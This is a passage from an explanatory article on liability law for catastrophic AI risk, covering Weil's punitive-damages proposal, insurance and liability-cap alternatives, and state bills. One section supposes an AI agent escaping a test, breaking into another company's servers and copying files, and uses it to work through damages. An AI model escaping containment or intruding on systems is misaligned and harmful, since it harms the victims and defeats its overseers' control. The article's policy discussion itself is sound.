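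State law is another obstacle, because courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on the risk of a harm that never happened. Ramakrishnan thinks some developers could meet the existing standard. He says a developer would "invite a punitive damages award" if it released a model knowing that the developer itself could not reduce a serious danger.

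### Who would set the odds?

Jurors would estimate *N* after hearing rival experts. Weil suggests that testers examine each route to catastrophe separately, estimating the chance that the model could follow it and then the chance that it would. If one expert put the chance of the $10 trillion loss at 1 in 10,000 and the other put it at 1 in a million, each plaintiff's award could be $100 million under the first estimate or $1 million under the second.

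Weil fairly replies that any safety rule depends on some estimate of the risk, and that regulators have to make theirs before anything has failed. He also says that juries need only be right on average, but nobody could check whether they were, since the disaster has never happened. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula, under which damages rise with the number of listed warning signs that a failure matches. Weil objects that many of the signs, such as whether a system improves itself, have no simple yes or no answer.

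The developer's own tests would often be the best evidence of *N*. Ramakrishnan warns that liability already discourages companies from looking for dangers, because a test result can later prove that they knew. Weil's definition of *N* includes what the developer should have known, so a company could not avoid liability entirely by refusing to test. It might still refuse, preferring to argue about what it should have known rather than hand over a frightening result.

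On the other hand, his rule would help plaintiffs' lawyers expose what developers know. The award would depend on the size of the catastrophic risk, so safety tests would become relevant evidence in an ordinary injury case. A patient from the drug trial could demand the developer's files, whereas Musk's lawyers could not make the dangers of AI an issue in a trial about a charity.

### Caps and public insurance

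*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes copying the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers alone would be liable for defined AI disasters, regardless of fault, up to a cap. Suing one party would reduce legal costs, and the cap would help make the risk insurable. The paper argues that the cap would change little because a company's assets already limit what it can pay, but this is true only if the cap is at least as high as those assets. Weil objects that a cap suits a law meant to compensate victims, whereas he wants the developer to fear the whole loss.

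*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that punitive damages for one accident, as Weil proposes, would send developers a clear enough signal about another. It proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums that rise with the risk. Developers would pay without anyone being injured first, but officials would have to estimate the same odds that jurors would under Weil's proposal.

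### A break-in with little damage

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in 2026, breaks into another company's servers and copies some files. The victim spends $500,000 on repairs and sues. If jurors think the test had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 million, or 20 times the repair bill. If they think the chance was 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 billion, or 2,000 times the bill. A nine-to-one limit on punitive damages would allow $4.5 million in either case, so their estimate would make no difference.

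If there is only one lawsuit, the last part of the formula always equals 1, and jurors would have to ask separately what would have prevented the break-in. Disconnecting the test from the internet would do a lot to stop a model from escaping during tests, but it would not help prevent a model from causing a disaster after release.

The victim might not get that far, because negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses and strict liability for dangerous activities usually covers only physical harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend negligence to financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a human criminal, which would help this victim more. The developer could also offer the victim the $500,000 immediately in return for silence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the vast majority of injury suits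 end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce findings of fact or precedents.

### What legislators have taken up

No court or legislature appears to have adopted punitive damages for an AI catastrophe that did not happen. Strict liability has attracted more interest. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose it on frontier developers for catastrophic harms.

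Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, according to Fortune (2026). The Illinois bill would instead exempt developers who publish safety documents from liability. It would apply to disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and OpenAI has publicly backed it, according to PPC Land (2026). Weil told Fortune that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible".

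He told AXRP that when American legislatures change the law on injury suits, they almost always make it harder to sue. He thought his plan might have a better chance once politicians were considering something more drastic, such as a ban on training models above a certain level. Florida's attorney general has since asked a judge for something nearly as drastic.
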